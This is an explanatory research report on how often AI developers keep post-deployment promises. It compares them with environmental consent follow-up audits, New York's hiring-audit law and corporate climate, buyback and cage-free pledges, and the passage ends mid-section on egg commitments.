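# Do AI developers follow through on post-deployment commitments to affected stakeholders?

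## What do AI developers promise to do after release, and what counts as keeping the promise?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly promise to reassess their systems after release, report what they learn, and act when a system puts someone at risk. Some of these promises appear in safety frameworks, which are a developer's published rules for testing models for serious risks and responding to the results. Others appear in system cards (the reports developers publish with new models), blog posts, or executives' remarks on social media. These promises matter because tests before release can't identify every risk. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. For many risks of manipulation, it prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

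It is hard to establish how often developers keep such promises because nobody maintains a complete list of them. Several partial lists exist. *AI companies' commitments*, from AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks safety practice at AI companies, announces a page of commitments and asks readers to send in any that are missing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, but only on severe risks, so it would not cover a promise to a bereaved family or a paying subscriber. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a dashboard of changes to safety policies and violations of them. *Artificial Guarantees*, from the advocacy group ControlAI, collects broken promises and inconsistent statements. It is evidence that failures happen, but we can't tell from it how common they are without a matching collection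 of kept promises.

### Three kinds of promise

A post-deployment commitment is a developer's public promise about what it will do once a system is in use. Statements of values do not qualify, nor do plans that a company describes as plans. AI Lab Watch urges companies to keep plans and binding commitments apart, but in practice the two often appear together. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the goals on its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments, but it promises to report whether it meets them. Anthropic could therefore miss a goal without breaking a commitment, as long as it reported the miss.

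Affected stakeholders are the people and groups a deployed system affects, whether or not they use it. They include users, their families, creators, people depicted in generated images, and whole communities. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework, a guide for companies reporting on human rights, defines them more narrowly, as individuals whose human rights a company's operations, products or services have affected or may affect. It also gives weight to their legitimate representatives, such as trade unions.

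A developer may make three kinds of promises: to revisit a released system, to publish results, or to respond to the people affected.

In its framework, OpenAI promises that every six months it will "determine whether to update the Model Report" for its most capable models. The report is OpenAI's record of a model's risks and safeguards. The company will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

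Anthropic's policy commits the company to publishing "a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Each report must cover every model publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and must describe noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards since the previous report.

One promise to respond comes from OpenAI's chief executive. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that if a user under 18 is having suicidal thoughts, "we will attempt to contact the users' parents", and that if this fails and harm is imminent, the company will contact the authorities. Other promises of this kind are more casual, such as Altman's assurance, recorded by Willison (2025), that OpenAI will give "plenty of notice" before it withdraws its GPT-4o model.

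The legal standing of these texts varies. OpenAI wrote its framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and Altman's promise appeared in a blog post. Much of what developers promise to affected people consists of voluntary pledges, which are public commitments that no law requires the company to make.

### What impact assessment calls follow-up

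The field of impact assessment has worked on the same problem for decades. An impact assessment is a study, usually made before approval or release, of a project's likely effects and how to limit them. The best-known form is the environmental impact assessment (EIA) of a mine, dam or motorway. Follow-up is the work done after approval. In *Exploring the Dimensions of EIA Follow-up*, Morrison-Saunders and Arts (2004) argue that protecting the environment depends on a project's real effects rather than its predicted ones, and that nobody learns what the real effects were without follow-up.

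Their paper uses a 2001 definition of follow-up with four elements. Monitoring means collecting data on the project's surroundings and on whether the project complies with its conditions. Evaluation means comparing the data with a benchmark. Management means deciding and acting on the findings, and communication means informing stakeholders of the results. *Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles* (Morrison-Saunders and Arts, 2024) widens communication to "engagement and communication", so that stakeholders can give input as well as receive news. It also adds a fifth element, governance, meaning the arrangements that make the other four happen.

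A promise to revisit a system is a promise of monitoring and evaluation. It includes management only if the developer also undertakes to act on what it finds. The OpenAI wording lacks that step, because updating a report does not change the project, which is what impact assessors mean by management. OpenAI also says that it may occasionally run lighter evaluations to see whether a model needs further safeguards, but "may" does not commit it to running them. A promise to publish corresponds to communication. A promise to respond combines management with engagement, since the developer has to act in a particular case and deal with a particular person.

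Governance measures support all three kinds of commitment, so they do not belong to any one of them. Anthropic's policy provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its implementation and a channel for staff to report noncompliance. OpenAI promises to assess its framework at least once every 12 months.

The comparison is limited because follow-up to an impact assessment is usually formalized when an authority approves the project, ideally as a legal condition of going ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that depend on it. Where no outside authority attaches conditions to a release, follow-up depends on the developer's own promise, whereas a mine's permit can require it.

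### Outcomes

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rates presidential promises as Promise Kept, Promise Broken, Compromise, In the Works or Stalled, based on "measurable outcomes, not intentions or efforts". That principle also applies to companies, but the scale needs adjusting because a company can edit its policy at any time, whereas a campaign promise stays as the candidate made it. Much of what a company promises also happens out of public view.

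| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | The developer did what it promised, in the promised form and by the promised date. |
| Kept late | The developer did what it promised, but after the date. |
| Partly kept | The developer did some of what it promised, or did it for only some of the systems or people covered. |
| Reinterpreted | The wording stayed the same, but the developer adopted a reading under which it owed less. |
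| Rewritten | The developer replaced the wording with a version that differs in substance. |
| Dropped | The developer withdrew the promise or left it undone, and put nothing in its place. |
| Unverifiable | Public evidence shows neither that the developer kept the promise nor that it broke it. |

A developer breaks a promise when it fails to do something that was due under wording still in force. Most broken promises therefore belong in the "dropped" row, but a company can also drop a promise without breaking it, by withdrawing it before anything falls due. The count excludes promises that are not yet due.

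Some outcomes are easy to classify. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, kept a promise late when it published a full safety framework six months after the deadline it had accepted, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings. Reinterpretation is more contentious. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated highly capable in cybersecurity. By Gallagher's account, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI answered that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to evaluate. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no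 ambiguity. Gallagher classes the case as "evading the rules". Calling it "reinterpreted" describes the same facts without judging who read the text correctly. Gallagher points out that no independent body had the power to make that judgement before the model was released.

It is harder still to judge whether a company has kept a promise when it rewrites the promise. Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds, until version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. The promise concerned building models more than looking after released ones, but the dispute over it applies to any promise a company can edit. Anthropic says it always intended the policy as a living document, and it publishes each new version with a log of changes. It also argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with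 the weakest protections set the pace. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the staff member who led the redrafting concedes that readers could easily take the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Outside opinion was divided. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the governance institute GovAI, concludes that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. It also raises the concern that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The expert reviewers behind the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index were more critical. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments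 to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". The reported finding does not specify which companies weakened their commitments and which eliminated them.

Nobody disputes that Anthropic changed the wording of its promise, or that the new wording commits the company to less. Scoring the old promise as kept would reward the company for editing it. Scoring it as broken would require showing that the company failed to pause when the old text required it. "Rewritten" is a better label for the old promise, and the new wording counts as a separate promise with its own record.

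Whether an outsider can check a promise depends heavily on how the developer phrased it. Anthropic promised a report every three to six months, so anyone can check whether one appeared on time. OpenAI makes its six-monthly decision internally, and the framework doesn't commit the company to announcing a decision not to update. If OpenAI says nothing after six months, outsiders can't tell whether it carried out a careful review or none. Altman's promise about parents depends on events that only OpenAI and the family can see. Privacy is a good reason to keep individual cases out of public view, but not to withhold totals. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a study of pledges from 2023, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

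A company's own announcement is weaker evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of its roadmap goals. One was to complete an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can see the announcement but not the report, so they can record only that Anthropic says it met the goal.

### The act and its purpose

A developer can do exactly what it promised and still not achieve what the promise was for. The 2024 guidance by Morrison-Saunders and Arts gives the example of a motorway. Building noise barriers beside the road counts as compliance, but the outcome is how much noise residents still hear, which has to be measured separately. Altman promised an attempt to reach a parent in order to keep the young person safe. The company might reach the parent without making the young person any safer, or it might fail to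 reach the parent but a friend might help instead.

Follow-through means doing what was promised, in the promised form and by the promised date, whether or not it has the intended effect. This is a fairer test of a company's word than results are, because a developer only partly controls the results, but it is also easier to pass. Anthropic commissions a third-party review of its policy roughly once a year, and specifies that the review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would show that the company followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures made anyone safer. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the separate framework it wrote for California's law, because the company designed that document to be easy to satisfy. This is a critic's interpretation of Anthropic's motives, but even if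 it is wrong, a high rate of follow-through may reflect either diligence or modest promises.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has made ten promises, all of them now due. Outsiders can confirm that it kept four and broke two, but they find no evidence either way on the other four.

The developer's follow-through rate is 40% (four out of ten) if silence counts as failure and 67% (four out of six) if the silent cases are left out.

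The 40% figure is a minimum, because it counts only the promises that outsiders can confirm the developer kept. The developer did not necessarily break the other 60%, since the evidence shows only two failures. The 67% figure covers only the six promises that outsiders could check. It holds for all ten only if the developer kept the other four at the same rate, and there are grounds for doubt, because companies have more reason to announce a success than a failure. The true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if the developer kept none of those four, to 80%, if it kept them all.

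The second method also rewards hiding failures. If the developer had hidden its two failures, it would have scored four out of four under the second method, but still 40% under the first. However, the first method penalises a company that kept a promise in private for good reason, as it might when contacting a family.

Even the total of ten depends on how promises are counted. Anthropic's reporting promise falls due two to four times a year, so an analyst could count it as one promise or several. Conditional promises are harder to count because they fall due only when triggered, and often only the company knows whether that has happened. Reporting the counts (four kept, two broken, four unverifiable) and the counting rule is more informative than reporting either percentage.

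## How often is the follow-up promised in impact assessments carried out?

When an authority approves a road, a mine or a housing estate, it usually attaches consent conditions that require the applicant to limit or make up for the damage. Because the conditions are written down and the site is known, researchers can visit years later and check whether they were met. In South Africa, New Zealand and England, researchers found that applicants had done between about half and two-thirds of what the conditions required. Most of these conditions were legally binding, so they were more enforceable than most of what AI developers promise.

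### Site inspections in three countries

The South African figures come from one part of the Eastern Cape province. Youthed (2009), in *Assessing and managing the potential for compliance default of applications*, followed up projects that the Queenstown office of the provincial environment department had approved. Youthed worked for the department at the time. Of 146 projects from applications made between 2000 and 2004, 29 had not started or could not be reached, which left 117, including roads, water supply schemes, fuel storage and low-income housing. Inspectors visited each site once or twice and recorded the share of conditions that the applicant had not met.

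The average default rate was 49%, and individual projects ranged from 0% to 100%. Twenty-four projects had no defaults and 18 had a rate of 90% or more, while only three fell between 1% and 20%. Youthed suspects that some applicants tried hard to comply with everything, and that inspectors may have forgiven them a few minor lapses. On average, inspectors could not monitor 37% of a project's conditions. Some conditions applied to a different stage of the project, and a site visit could not show whether others had been met, such as a requirement to run an environmental education programme.

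Brown, Clarkson and colleagues (2013), in *Ecological compensation*, studied a narrower duty. Ecological compensation is conservation work, such as planting or pest control, that an applicant must do in return for damage the project will cause. They assessed 245 conditions in 81 cases across New Zealand, generally by visiting the site, and scored each condition from 0 (no apparent attempt) to 3 (satisfactory). They rated 64.8% of the conditions as satisfactory and found no apparent attempt for 15.2%, with the remaining fifth in between. The sample was not random, because New Zealand had no national register of consents to draw from. Local councils nominated most of the cases, and expert advisers suggested several prominent ones.

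More recent evidence comes from England. For *Lost Nature*, Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite (2024) checked 42 housing estates in five local planning authorities against the plans the builders had agreed to. Between June and August 2024, they walked every street, inspected the trees on public land and searched the outsides of the houses for nesting and roosting boxes. They found 53% of the promised ecological features in place, or 34% when trees were excluded. About three-quarters of the bird and bat boxes were missing. Twelve estates had plans for hedgehog gaps in fences, but only two had usable ones.

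Wild Justice, a campaign group, commissioned the English survey, but the method was simple enough for a sceptic to repeat. The method's main weakness is that a visitor cannot always tell whether a builder never sowed a meadow or a contractor later killed it by mowing. Chapman and colleagues therefore measured the whole estate's compliance, not just the builder's.

| Study | Place | What the researchers checked | Share met |
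|---|---|---|---|
| Youthed | Eastern Cape, South Africa | Consent conditions of 117 projects | 51% on average |
| Brown and colleagues | New Zealand | 245 compensation conditions in 81 cases | 64.8% |
| Chapman and colleagues | England | Ecological features on 42 housing estates | 53% (34% without trees) |

Older audits gave results in the same range. Brown and colleagues cite one from Western Australia, where applicants met 63% of the conditions on artificial waterways. They also cite one on replacement wetlands in Michigan, where a county road agency met 44% of its requirements and other permit holders met 60%.

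None of these figures is a national rate. Youthed had the most complete sample, covering nearly every approved project from one office over five years, but would extend the results only to the rest of the province, and cautiously. Chapman and colleagues found that average compliance ranged from 44% to 64% across their five authorities, and they consider that consistent enough to expect similar rates anywhere in England.

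### What nobody checks

The researchers in New Zealand visited the sites partly because councils' own monitoring records were often missing, incomplete or out of date. In a government survey that Brown and colleagues cite, councils reported in 2010–11 that they had monitored 68% of the consents that required monitoring, and that 72% of the monitored consents complied.

Councils monitored 68% of the consents that needed checking and found that applicants had complied with 72% of those, so they could confirm compliance for only 49% of all the consents that needed checking. If applicants also complied with every unmonitored consent, the true rate would have been 81%. The official 72% holds for the whole group only if applicants complied with unmonitored consents at the same rate as monitored ones.

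*The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process* (Ahammed, 2007) compared arrangements in three Australian states against 51 criteria. New South Wales failed 26 of them, Western Australia 28 and South Australia 39. Monitoring took place in all three, but regulators relied heavily on applicants for information. Ahammed found no real enforcement in practice, so whether anyone did the work depended on the applicant's own commitment.

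### Which conditions applicants meet

Applicants in New Zealand met 82.6% of administrative conditions, such as submitting a plan, paying a sum or transferring land, but only 49.6% of conditions that required work on the ground, such as planting and fencing. The overall rate of 64.8% therefore somewhat overstates how well they did, because they more often missed the conditions that helped wildlife most directly.

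Compliance also varied with timing and with who proposed the condition. Applicants met 75.2% of the conditions due before or during the project, against 56.8% of those due afterwards. They met 71.9% of the conditions they had proposed themselves and 51.2% of those that came from someone else. The gap was wider between compensation raised early in the planning process (79.0%) and compensation raised late, typically around the time of approval (44.6%). Brown and colleagues did not test what caused these correlations. Applicants who raise compensation early may care more about it.

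Upkeep was often poor in England. Most landscape plans provided for replacing dead trees during an estate's first five years, but Chapman and colleagues found that at most sites, dead trees had been left standing or removed without being replaced. Contractors mowed some wildflower meadows every fortnight as if they were lawns. The researchers judged that meadow upkeep rarely if ever met the standard in the management plan.

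Compliance did not depend consistently on the type of organisation responsible. In the Eastern Cape, public bodies were the applicants for every project in complete default, while private applicants accounted for more than half of the projects with no default. In New Zealand, public bodies and state-owned enterprises did better, meeting 75.5% of their conditions, compared with 65.5% for private companies and 54.7% for private individuals. In England, there was no significant difference between large national housebuilders and small local ones. Where Chapman and colleagues visited several estates by the same housebuilder, the results varied considerably from one estate to another.

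### Why follow-up lapses

By approving a project, an authority usually gives up its best means of getting what it still needs from the applicant. Youthed thinks the most plausible explanation for the high default rate is that many applicants see the assessment as a formality required to get a permit, but calls this conjecture. Consistent with this explanation, applicants often failed to submit documents due after approval, including emergency plans for sewage works and operating plans for landfill sites.

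Applicants may be more likely to comply when they expect to apply again. Fuel and telecommunications companies in the Eastern Cape needed approval for one site after another, and their projects were among those with no default. Youthed suggests that these companies had an interest in keeping a clean record because a bad one could have jeopardised later applications.

Regulators also lack staff. English councils cut their spending on planning by 43% between 2010 and 2021, and Chapman and colleagues report that most enforcement teams can only respond to complaints from the public. Few enforcement officers are trained to tell one seed mix from another, so a missing meadow is a low priority compared with an illegal building. Some New Zealand councils had no staff to monitor the consents they issued. In the Resource Management Law Association's article *Environmental compliance* (2017), Marie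 Brown, who led the compensation study, warned that in these councils "consents are going out the door with no anticipation of monitoring".

There is weak evidence that follow-up visits reduce default. The Eastern Cape department began its follow-up around the end of 2003. Average default ranged from 46% to 56% for applications from 1999 to 2003, then fell to 34% for those from 2004 and 29% for those from 2005. Youthed considers the visits the most likely cause, since word gets around that the authority is checking, but accepts that the timing may be a coincidence. The study had no comparison region, and inspectors were unable to monitor 50% of conditions for the 2005 applications, up from 35% for those from 2003.

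Requiring applicants to monitor themselves looked less promising. In New Zealand, applicants met 63.7% of conditions in consents that required them to monitor, no better than the 67.6% they met in consents without that requirement. They met only 63.6% of the monitoring conditions. Brown and colleagues also saw signs that councils did not always acknowledge or act on the reports they received, which may have led applicants to think nobody read them. Bonds, which let a council pay for the work with the applicant's money if the applicant defaults, made little practical difference either. Applicants met 66.0% of conditions in cases with a bond and 64.0% in cases without one. The researchers note that councils often set bonds too low to cover the cost of the work.

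Vague wording leaves room for disagreement. Youthed observes that an authority that asks for "adequate" erosion protection may expect stone-lined drains, while the applicant considers one or two earth ditches adequate. Applicants seldom acted on conditions phrased as strong recommendations. One approval for a water supply scheme recommended planting trees beside the taps, where they would give shade and use the spilled water, but nobody planted them. The predictions in impact assessments are also often hard to test. Youthed cites a study of eight British projects in which 43% of the predictions could not be audited for lack of data or suitable information, and another in which the figure was 88%.

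Applicants have a fair defence in some of these cases. Youthed cites an earlier Canadian study, which found that the rules on how far contractors had to store fuel from water were wholly impractical on site and recommended changing them. A high default rate can therefore reflect badly written conditions as well as careless applicants.

It is often unclear who is responsible for the follow-up. Many English councils no longer take over the public land on new estates, so management companies, their contractors or the residents have to look after it. On one estate in the east of England, the builder had sent an information pack to the first house on the road, asking the occupants to organise their neighbours to maintain a large area set aside for nature. The residents who took this on were all in their late sixties or older, and none had any ecological training. Chapman and colleagues found them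 preparing to use a digger to clear ditches that were part of a habitat for protected newts.

Instructions can also fail to reach the right workers inside a company. Builders are supposed to set some bird and bat boxes into the walls of new houses, but the boxes often aren't on the drawings that bricklayers use. In South Africa, commitments tended to lapse between construction and operation. Municipalities built sewage works and other basic services with grants, then had to maintain them from budgets that seldom covered repairs.

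### Unmet conditions and actual harm

Failing to meet a condition does not always damage the environment. In the Eastern Cape, Youthed also rated each project's overall effect on a five-point scale. The effect was low for 58% of projects and high for 1%. Damage tended to rise with default, but the link was moderate (a rank correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). In 39% of projects, applicants defaulted on at least half of the conditions but the damage was less than medium. Many of their lapses concerned litter or missing documents.

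The one project with a high rating was a road upgrade with significant defaults, where there was severe erosion and a bridge collapsed into the river. Four other projects, including two major road upgrades, had low default but at least medium damage. Contractors on those two roads worked under close environmental supervision, but building a large road disturbs a lot of ground even when everyone follows the rules.

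Compliance rates hide these differences because they usually count every condition equally. Leaving litter in a site camp and digging sand out of a sensitive floodplain each add one default to the total. Counting this way can also make an applicant look good. Chapman and colleagues found that too many of their higher-scoring estates had scored well because their plans asked for little. They also saw bird boxes that faced south without shade, where the chicks could overheat, and in one case boxes hung upside down.

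### Assessments of algorithms

Governments have begun to ask for comparable assessments of software, but outsiders can't check software against its plans by visiting a site. In Canada, a Treasury Board directive requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system for administrative decisions, such as who qualifies for a benefit.

The assessment is a scored questionnaire. Officials answer questions about the system's purpose, its data and the people its decisions affect, and the answers produce an impact score. A second set of questions covers safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of the points on these has its impact score reduced by 15%. The final score places the system in one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. Higher levels carry stricter requirements, such as outside review and more human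 involvement in decisions.

Two of the directive's duties resemble the promises AI developers make. The department must publish the results, and it must review and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. A published assessment is evidence that the department met the first duty. But a count of published assessments isn't a compliance rate, because the count leaves out other systems that should have had one, and an old assessment may mean either that the system hasn't changed or that nobody has looked at it again.

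The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has the same limitation. It gives public bodies a common form for publishing what an algorithmic tool does and how officials use it, and central government departments must complete one for each tool within its scope. Without a list of every tool in scope, outsiders cannot tell whether the number of records has risen because departments have become more open or because they have bought more tools.

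New York City's law on hiring software has attracted closer study. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP began enforcing the law in July 2023.

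About five months later, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. The employer decides whether its tool fits that description. Two companies could use identical software, and only one of them would owe an audit. A company with no published audit might use no such tool, might have put the report somewhere hard to find, or might have commissioned the audit and then decided that publishing it was too risky. The researchers call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that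 complied but can't tell how many failed to, just as they can't tell how many unverifiable promises were broken.

Employers had a motive not to publish their audits. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a published audit could expose a company to a discrimination claim that costs far more. Nearly all the audits the students found reported a ratio above 0.8, which means the tool selected members of the less favoured group more than four-fifths as often as the comparison group. American employers treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb for avoiding scrutiny. The published audits may therefore be the more favourable ones.

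The city did little to find out what the silence meant. New York State's Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline were misrouted and never reached it. An IT provider's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the audit also found the department had received only two complaints in two years. In its review of 32 companies, the department found one problem where the state's auditors found at least 17.

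The small number of complaints is not evidence that employers were obeying the law. Job seekers seldom know that software has scored them, and most hotline callers would have failed to register a complaint if their calls had been handled like the auditors'. The gap between one problem and 17 also means an official count of violations may depend more on how thoroughly the regulator checks than on how employers behave.

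Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, and describes more aggressive enforcement in general. More inspectors should find more missing audits, but they won't change a definition that lets employers decide whether the law applies to them. McDonough (2026) reported in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* that the city had only partially carried out the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations on the government's own use of AI.

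### What the rates predict for AI developers

The 50% to 65% from the environmental audits shouldn't be applied to AI companies, mainly because an AI developer usually needs nobody's approval to release a model, so no authority can refuse the next release because the company neglected the follow-up it promised for the last one. Fuel companies in the Eastern Cape had to return to the same office for their next permit. An AI developer with a poor record may lose customers or its reputation, but it doesn't ordinarily lose permission to release models. This difference alone should make follow-through on AI promises lower.

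Other differences suggest that AI developers may follow through more often. They write most of their own promises, and applicants in New Zealand kept to conditions they had proposed more often than to conditions that others imposed. Many of the developers' promises also concern documents, and the New Zealand applicants did best on conditions of that kind. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still change it years later, whereas a housebuilder sells the houses and leaves. The company therefore lacks one common excuse for not following through, though it may not have given anyone the job of checking.

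The pattern within the environmental results is probably a better guide to how AI developers will behave than the overall rate. If they behave like other applicants, they will publish reports more reliably than they do practical work for particular people. Anthropic's promise of regular risk reports would be more likely to be kept than Altman's promise to try to reach the parents of a suicidal teenager. Promises that require steady attention for years would be kept less often than those a company can fulfil once, especially when another team takes over responsibility from the one that built the product.

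New York's experience is most relevant to promises that let the company decide whether they apply. One example is OpenAI's promise to decide every six months whether to update a model's report. An outsider who finds no update, much like the students who found no audit, can't tell whether the company broke its promise or decided that no update was needed.

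## How often do companies in other industries keep voluntary pledges?

A company that misses its own climate target usually breaks a promise but no rule, unlike a builder who ignores a consent condition. Most AI developers are in much the same position. Researchers and campaigners have tracked the outcomes of corporate pledges on carbon emissions, cage-free eggs and deforestation, and financial economists have checked whether companies buy back their own shares after announcing that they will. Companies kept 92% of one large group of egg pledges, but very few companies with deforestation pledges could show that they had removed deforestation from their supply chains by their own deadlines.

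### Emission targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed up 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies reported their targets and progress to CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which collects climate data from businesses. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of either the company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

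Jiang and colleagues found that 633 companies met their targets and 88 failed. The other 320 had targets that the researchers describe as having "disappeared". These companies stopped reporting on their targets before the final results were due, without having met them, but kept reporting to CDP on other matters.

The success rate depends on how one counts the targets that disappeared, just as the follow-through rate for the ten hypothetical AI promises depended on how one counted those with no reported outcome.

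| Treatment of the 320 companies whose targets vanished | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 of 721 | 87.8% |
| Estimate their results from their published emissions | 751 of 1,041 | 72.1% |
| Count them all as failures | 633 of 1,041 | 60.8% |

The middle row can be estimated because many of these companies kept publishing their total emissions. For vanished targets that set a fixed limit on emissions, Jiang and colleagues compared the limit with the company's 2020 emissions and found that 63.2% of these companies would have missed it. If that share holds for all 320 companies, about 118 met the target they had stopped mentioning, which brings the total number of companies that met their targets to 751.

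Of the 721 companies that reported a result, 88 (12.2%) had missed their targets. The companies that reported nothing were therefore about five times as likely to have fallen short, and leaving them out makes the overall record look much better than it was. The pandemic does not explain most of the missing reports, since only 15% of the companies that reported nothing dropped their targets in 2020. These companies had also been more likely than the successful ones to be behind schedule in earlier years.

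Even 60.8% may be too high, because companies reported their own results and a company that met one target but dropped another counts as a success. But some companies dropped a target to adopt a harder one. Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had set new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045. A new target may be better for the climate, but it doesn't show whether the company met the old one.

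Counting only admitted failures would be especially misleading in the energy industry, where only two companies reported a failure but about 39% stopped reporting on their targets, the highest share of any industry.

Companies that failed to meet their pledges seldom drew attention to the failure. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of these 88 companies, and only 26 of those acknowledged the miss. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their pledges. The press covered three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances.

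The researchers also found that missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, shareholder proposals or the tone of media coverage. Environmental ratings did not generally fall, although one agency gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. But companies' ratings and media coverage had improved when they first announced their targets.

The press reported only three of the failures: those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. Headlines named the missed targets at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, and their shares did 4.2% and 5.8% worse than expected, respectively, in the days around the articles. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't establish that the coverage caused any of this. All three companies had admitted their failures in their own reports, and Jiang and colleagues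 worry that honest companies may end up worse off than those that say nothing.

### The reward for announcing

Organisational researchers call it "decoupling" when an organisation adopts a formal policy but carries on as before. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied it in share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from investors. In the 1980s, American investors were pressing executives to show that they served shareholders, and buybacks were a popular way to do so. The 412 companies in the sample adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years.

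Companies benefited as soon as they announced a plan to buy back shares. Their share prices tended to rise, and the announcement could relieve pressure for changes that executives would have liked less, such as closer control by the board. A plan stated how many shares the company would buy but not when, so executives could leave it unfinished and keep the cash for their own purposes, such as acquisitions. Investors had little reason to check, because financial researchers at the time treated buyback announcements as good news and did not study whether companies carried them out.

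Companies bought back fewer of the promised shares when the chief executive had more power over the board. They also bought back fewer when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left plans unfinished. Westphal and Zajac take this as a sign that directors learned from one another that leaving a plan unfinished had few consequences. These effects were small. When a chief executive's power was one standard deviation higher, the share of a plan completed each year was about 0.4 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 9%.

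Many companies also adopted long-term incentive plans that were supposed to tie the chief executive's pay to performance, but 54% of them never granted any shares under the plans. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) found that shareholders could react well to such symbolic plans, and that adopting them deterred more substantial reforms. An unkept promise can therefore do further harm if it persuades people to stop asking for more substantial reforms.

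Researchers disagree about how much of their promised share buybacks companies completed. The averages in Westphal and Zajac's data imply that companies bought a little over 40% of the shares, though some of the plans may still have been running. *Actual share reacquisitions in open-market repurchase programs* (Stephens and Weisbach, 1998) estimates that companies bought 74% to 82% within three years, based on 450 programmes from 1981 to 1990. The amount is hard to establish partly because American companies did not then have to report their repurchases, so researchers had to estimate them, as *Inflexibility of Share Repurchases* explains.

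Companies also have a reasonable defence for not completing share buybacks. Stephens and Weisbach point out that this kind of programme does not commit a company to buying a specified number of shares, and Westphal and Zajac accept that a price war or an unexpected research project may use up the money. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study*, finance professor David Ikenberry concludes that companies sometimes announce buybacks they never intend to make, but that the "vast majority" of programmes are well intentioned.

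From January 2004, American regulators required companies to disclose their buybacks every quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (Simkovic, 2007) tracked 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies were more likely to complete them than before, and completed them sooner. *Inflexibility of Share Repurchases* cites later work by Bonaime, who found that companies announced fewer and smaller programmes after the rule change. The completion rate may therefore have risen partly because companies stopped announcing plans they did not expect to finish.

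### Cage-free eggs

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal protection groups, checks each year which food companies have kept their promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Humane League founded the coalition, which has 84 member groups, according to Foodservice Footprint's *Food businesses crack cage-free challenge*. In August 2025, The Humane League's Sarfas announced in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that companies had fulfilled 92% of the commitments due by the end of 2024, up from 89% a year earlier. The count covers 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*.

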